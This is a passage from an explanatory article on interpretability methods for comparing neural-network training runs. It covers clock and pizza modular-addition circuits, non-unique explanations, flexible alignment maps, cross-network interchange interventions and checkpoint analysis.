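| Network | Gradient symmetricity | Distance irrelevance |
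|---|---|---|
| Constant attention, classified as pizza | 99.37% | 0.17 |
| Ordinary attention, classified as clock | 33.36% | 0.85 |

When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in the constant-attention network, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in its scores and the clock formula about 75%. Accuracy was 32.8% with one circle and 91.4% with three.

They then varied the strength of attention between these two extremes. Stronger attention led to clock-like networks and weaker attention to pizza-like ones, with possible hybrids in between. But only 34% of the one-layer transformers represented the numbers as circles, so most fit neither account.

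### One algorithm at a higher level

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) argues that clock and pizza networks carry out the same abstract algorithm. It resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which can be used to reconstruct a number from several remainders. For example, a number from 0 to 14 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and 4 when divided by 5 must be 14.

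A prime modulus such as 59 can't be split into smaller factors like this. According to McCracken and colleagues, networks use an approximate version. Each neuron has a frequency f and becomes active for a group of possible answers that are near each other on the corresponding circle. The network combines the groups from several frequencies, with a total score of

h(c) = Σ cos(2πf(c − a − b)/n),

where n is the modulus and the sum runs over the network's frequencies. Every term is 1 for the correct answer. For a wrong answer, the terms usually disagree, so its total is lower.

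The paper proves that a few frequencies are enough. With m random frequencies, the correct answer leads every other by more than δm, with probability at least ρ, if

m > ( 2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ) ) / ( ln(π/δ) − 1 ).

For n = 59, ρ = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, the right-hand side is 4.65, so five frequencies give the correct answer a lead of at least 10% of its score with 90% probability. Earlier studies had found three to seven frequencies in networks that learn their own representations of the numbers. In the new experiments, clock-like, pizza-like and simpler networks all used a number of frequencies that grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus.

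McCracken and colleagues also replaced neurons with fitted sine waves. In simple multilayer networks, sums of separate waves in a and b were enough to keep accuracy at 100%. Later layers of transformers also needed waves that depend on a + b. This supports a shared template, but the researchers accept that very different clock and pizza circuits can implement it. They compare this to implementing one search algorithm with different data structures.

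Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and argue that the clock circuit does not occur naturally. They examined first-layer neurons that share a frequency in trained clock and pizza networks published by Zhong and colleagues. In both networks, two directions explained more than 99% of these neurons' variance and formed the disc expected under the pizza account, in which the network adds two points on a circle.

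They proved that the disc appears when each neuron responds to a and b with the same phase, so that its two waves peak at the same number. If the phases are independent, the result is a torus, a doughnut-shaped surface that needs four dimensions. In hundreds of new networks, the phases mostly matched whether attention was constant or ordinary. The difference between the two distributions was statistically significant but small. It was 0.024, compared with 0.097 and 0.124 on the same measure between these networks and networks that simply add the two representations.

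The shared first-layer geometry is good evidence that clock and pizza are related solutions, but Zhong and colleagues measured large differences in how the networks' outputs respond to the inputs. The networks therefore match if φ records only the first-layer geometry, but not if it also records gradient symmetricity.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on neural networks' internal mechanisms, points out that a circuit of interacting components is only one way to describe a mechanism. It gives the example of early studies that described recurrent networks as automata moving between a few states. Researchers comparing a curriculum run with its baseline therefore need to choose the level of description before they look at the results. Otherwise, they can change the level to conclude either that the two mechanisms are the same or that they differ.

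### Several explanations for one network

Even at a fixed level of description, a network may have more than one valid explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested this on networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. One had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A programmer could write XOR as "at least one, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". These formulas use different intermediate steps but always give the same answer.

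The researchers looked for explanations in two ways. In the first, they searched for a circuit, a part of the network that gives the correct outputs by itself, and then interpreted its units. They found several circuits that worked perfectly, and a single circuit could have several consistent interpretations. In the second, they started with an algorithm and looked for its intermediate variables in the network. They tested each match with interchange interventions, which replace a variable's value with the value it takes on another input, in both the algorithm and the network. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of interventions after which the algorithm and the network give the same output. More than one algorithm reached 100% accuracy, and the same algorithm could match several parts of the network.

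Finding one algorithm in the curriculum run and another in the baseline doesn't show that the networks differ, because both algorithms might fit both networks. The researcher has to test every candidate algorithm on every run. A difference is convincing only if some algorithm fits one group of runs and fails on the other under the same test.

Méloux and colleagues discuss several replies to their results. An explanation may not have to be unique if it predicts the network's behaviour or allows researchers to control it. Researchers could also adopt stricter criteria, or require several complementary kinds of evidence, as in the permutation study. Models in that study had the associative signature in probing if and only if they had it in patching, so an alternative explanation would have to account for both results and for the behaviour on long sequences. Larger tasks also provide more interventions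 that could rule out a candidate explanation than XOR does with its four inputs, although they allow more candidates too.

### Maps that are too flexible

An algorithm's variables rarely correspond to single units, so researchers often train an alignment map that translates a layer's activations into those variables. They change a variable, convert the result back into activations, and run the rest of the network. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the map can be any reversible function, every algorithm that solves a task matches every network that solves it. The proof's main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations, that every layer can produce every possible output, and that the network is large enough to fit the algorithm.

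A flexible map can compute the algorithm's answers itself. If each input produces a distinct pattern of activations, the map can identify the input from that pattern and then set the activations so that the network outputs the answer the algorithm requires. An overly flexible stitch could solve its task in the same way.

The experiments show that such maps can also be learned. In one task, a language model had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with the correct name. The candidate algorithm had one internal variable for the order of the names. With a nonlinear map, Pythia models with random weights matched this algorithm perfectly, although they couldn't do the task. In a simpler equality task, nonlinear maps reached over 80% on random networks.

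Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that their proof relies on extreme overfitting. It shows that a map exists, but not that a researcher could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. In the equality task, one of the three candidate algorithms stayed at about 50% with every kind of map. The researchers suggest that their nonlinear map was too small to represent the necessary function. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) also points to alignments that multilayer reversible networks failed to learn, and notes that the theorem depends on leaving the maps completely unconstrained.

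A comparison of two runs should use one restricted class of maps, such as rotations, for every network. It should also measure accuracy on new inputs and include networks with random weights. If the random networks match the algorithm as well as the trained ones do, the test can't detect what training changed. However, a restricted class of maps can miss information that a network stores in a more complicated form.

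### Exchanging information between networks

Instead of comparing each run with a written algorithm, researchers can intervene across the runs. Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, proposes a method that combines stitching with interchange interventions. It trains a rotation for each network that collects the information relevant to behaviour in a chosen set of dimensions. The researcher then replaces those dimensions in one network with the corresponding dimensions from the other:

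h_new = Q_B⁻¹( (1 − D)·Q_B·h_B + D·Q_A·h_A ).

Here h_A and h_B are the two networks' activations, Q_A and Q_B are the trained rotations (which can also include uniform scaling), and D selects the dimensions to exchange. The other dimensions of network B do not change. In a counting task, for example, the researcher can transfer the number of objects in A's input to B and check whether B then produces that many responses.

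Grant's method tests exchanges between the two networks in both directions, and between two inputs within each network. Stitching can pass on shape information that a colour network carries but never uses, and the within-network test guards against this. Exchanging shape between two inputs of the colour network wouldn't change its answers, so the network would fail the test.

As with CKA and stitching, the inputs have to include conflict images, because otherwise exchanging colour and exchanging shape have the same expected result.

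Grant applied the method to small recurrent networks and transformers trained on number tasks to over 99.99% accuracy. The results indicate that recurrent networks can encode numbers differently depending on the task, even when they perform each task almost perfectly. In a curriculum study, where all the networks learn the same task, the comparison should again include exchanges between baseline seeds.

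### Internal changes across checkpoints

Each of these tests describes one checkpoint, but the speed-only hypothesis concerns the whole run. Sutter and colleagues followed a 410-million-parameter Pythia model through training, and it began to succeed at the names task around step 3,000. With an eight-layer nonlinear map, its activations matched the candidate algorithm almost perfectly at every checkpoint, including the one with random weights. One- and two-layer maps reached a perfect match only later in training. The match with a linear map improved roughly in step with the model's accuracy and was close to perfect only at the end.

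The choice of map therefore changes when the algorithm seems to appear. A researcher who used an eight-layer map on one run and a linear map on another could find a large difference in timing even if the runs were identical. If the researcher uses the same linear map for both, they can plot the match against reference loss, just as they would plot reliance on a cue.

Different layers can also develop at different times. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) notes that in networks trained on modular addition, the last layer's weights usually form a visible circle before the representations of the input numbers settle. Two checkpoints could therefore have similar last layers but different input representations only because one is further along in training.

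Measuring both layers throughout training helps distinguish the hypotheses, because the same τ must align both layers. If the circle forms first in the last layer in the baseline but first in the input representations in the curriculum run, no τ can match the two runs.
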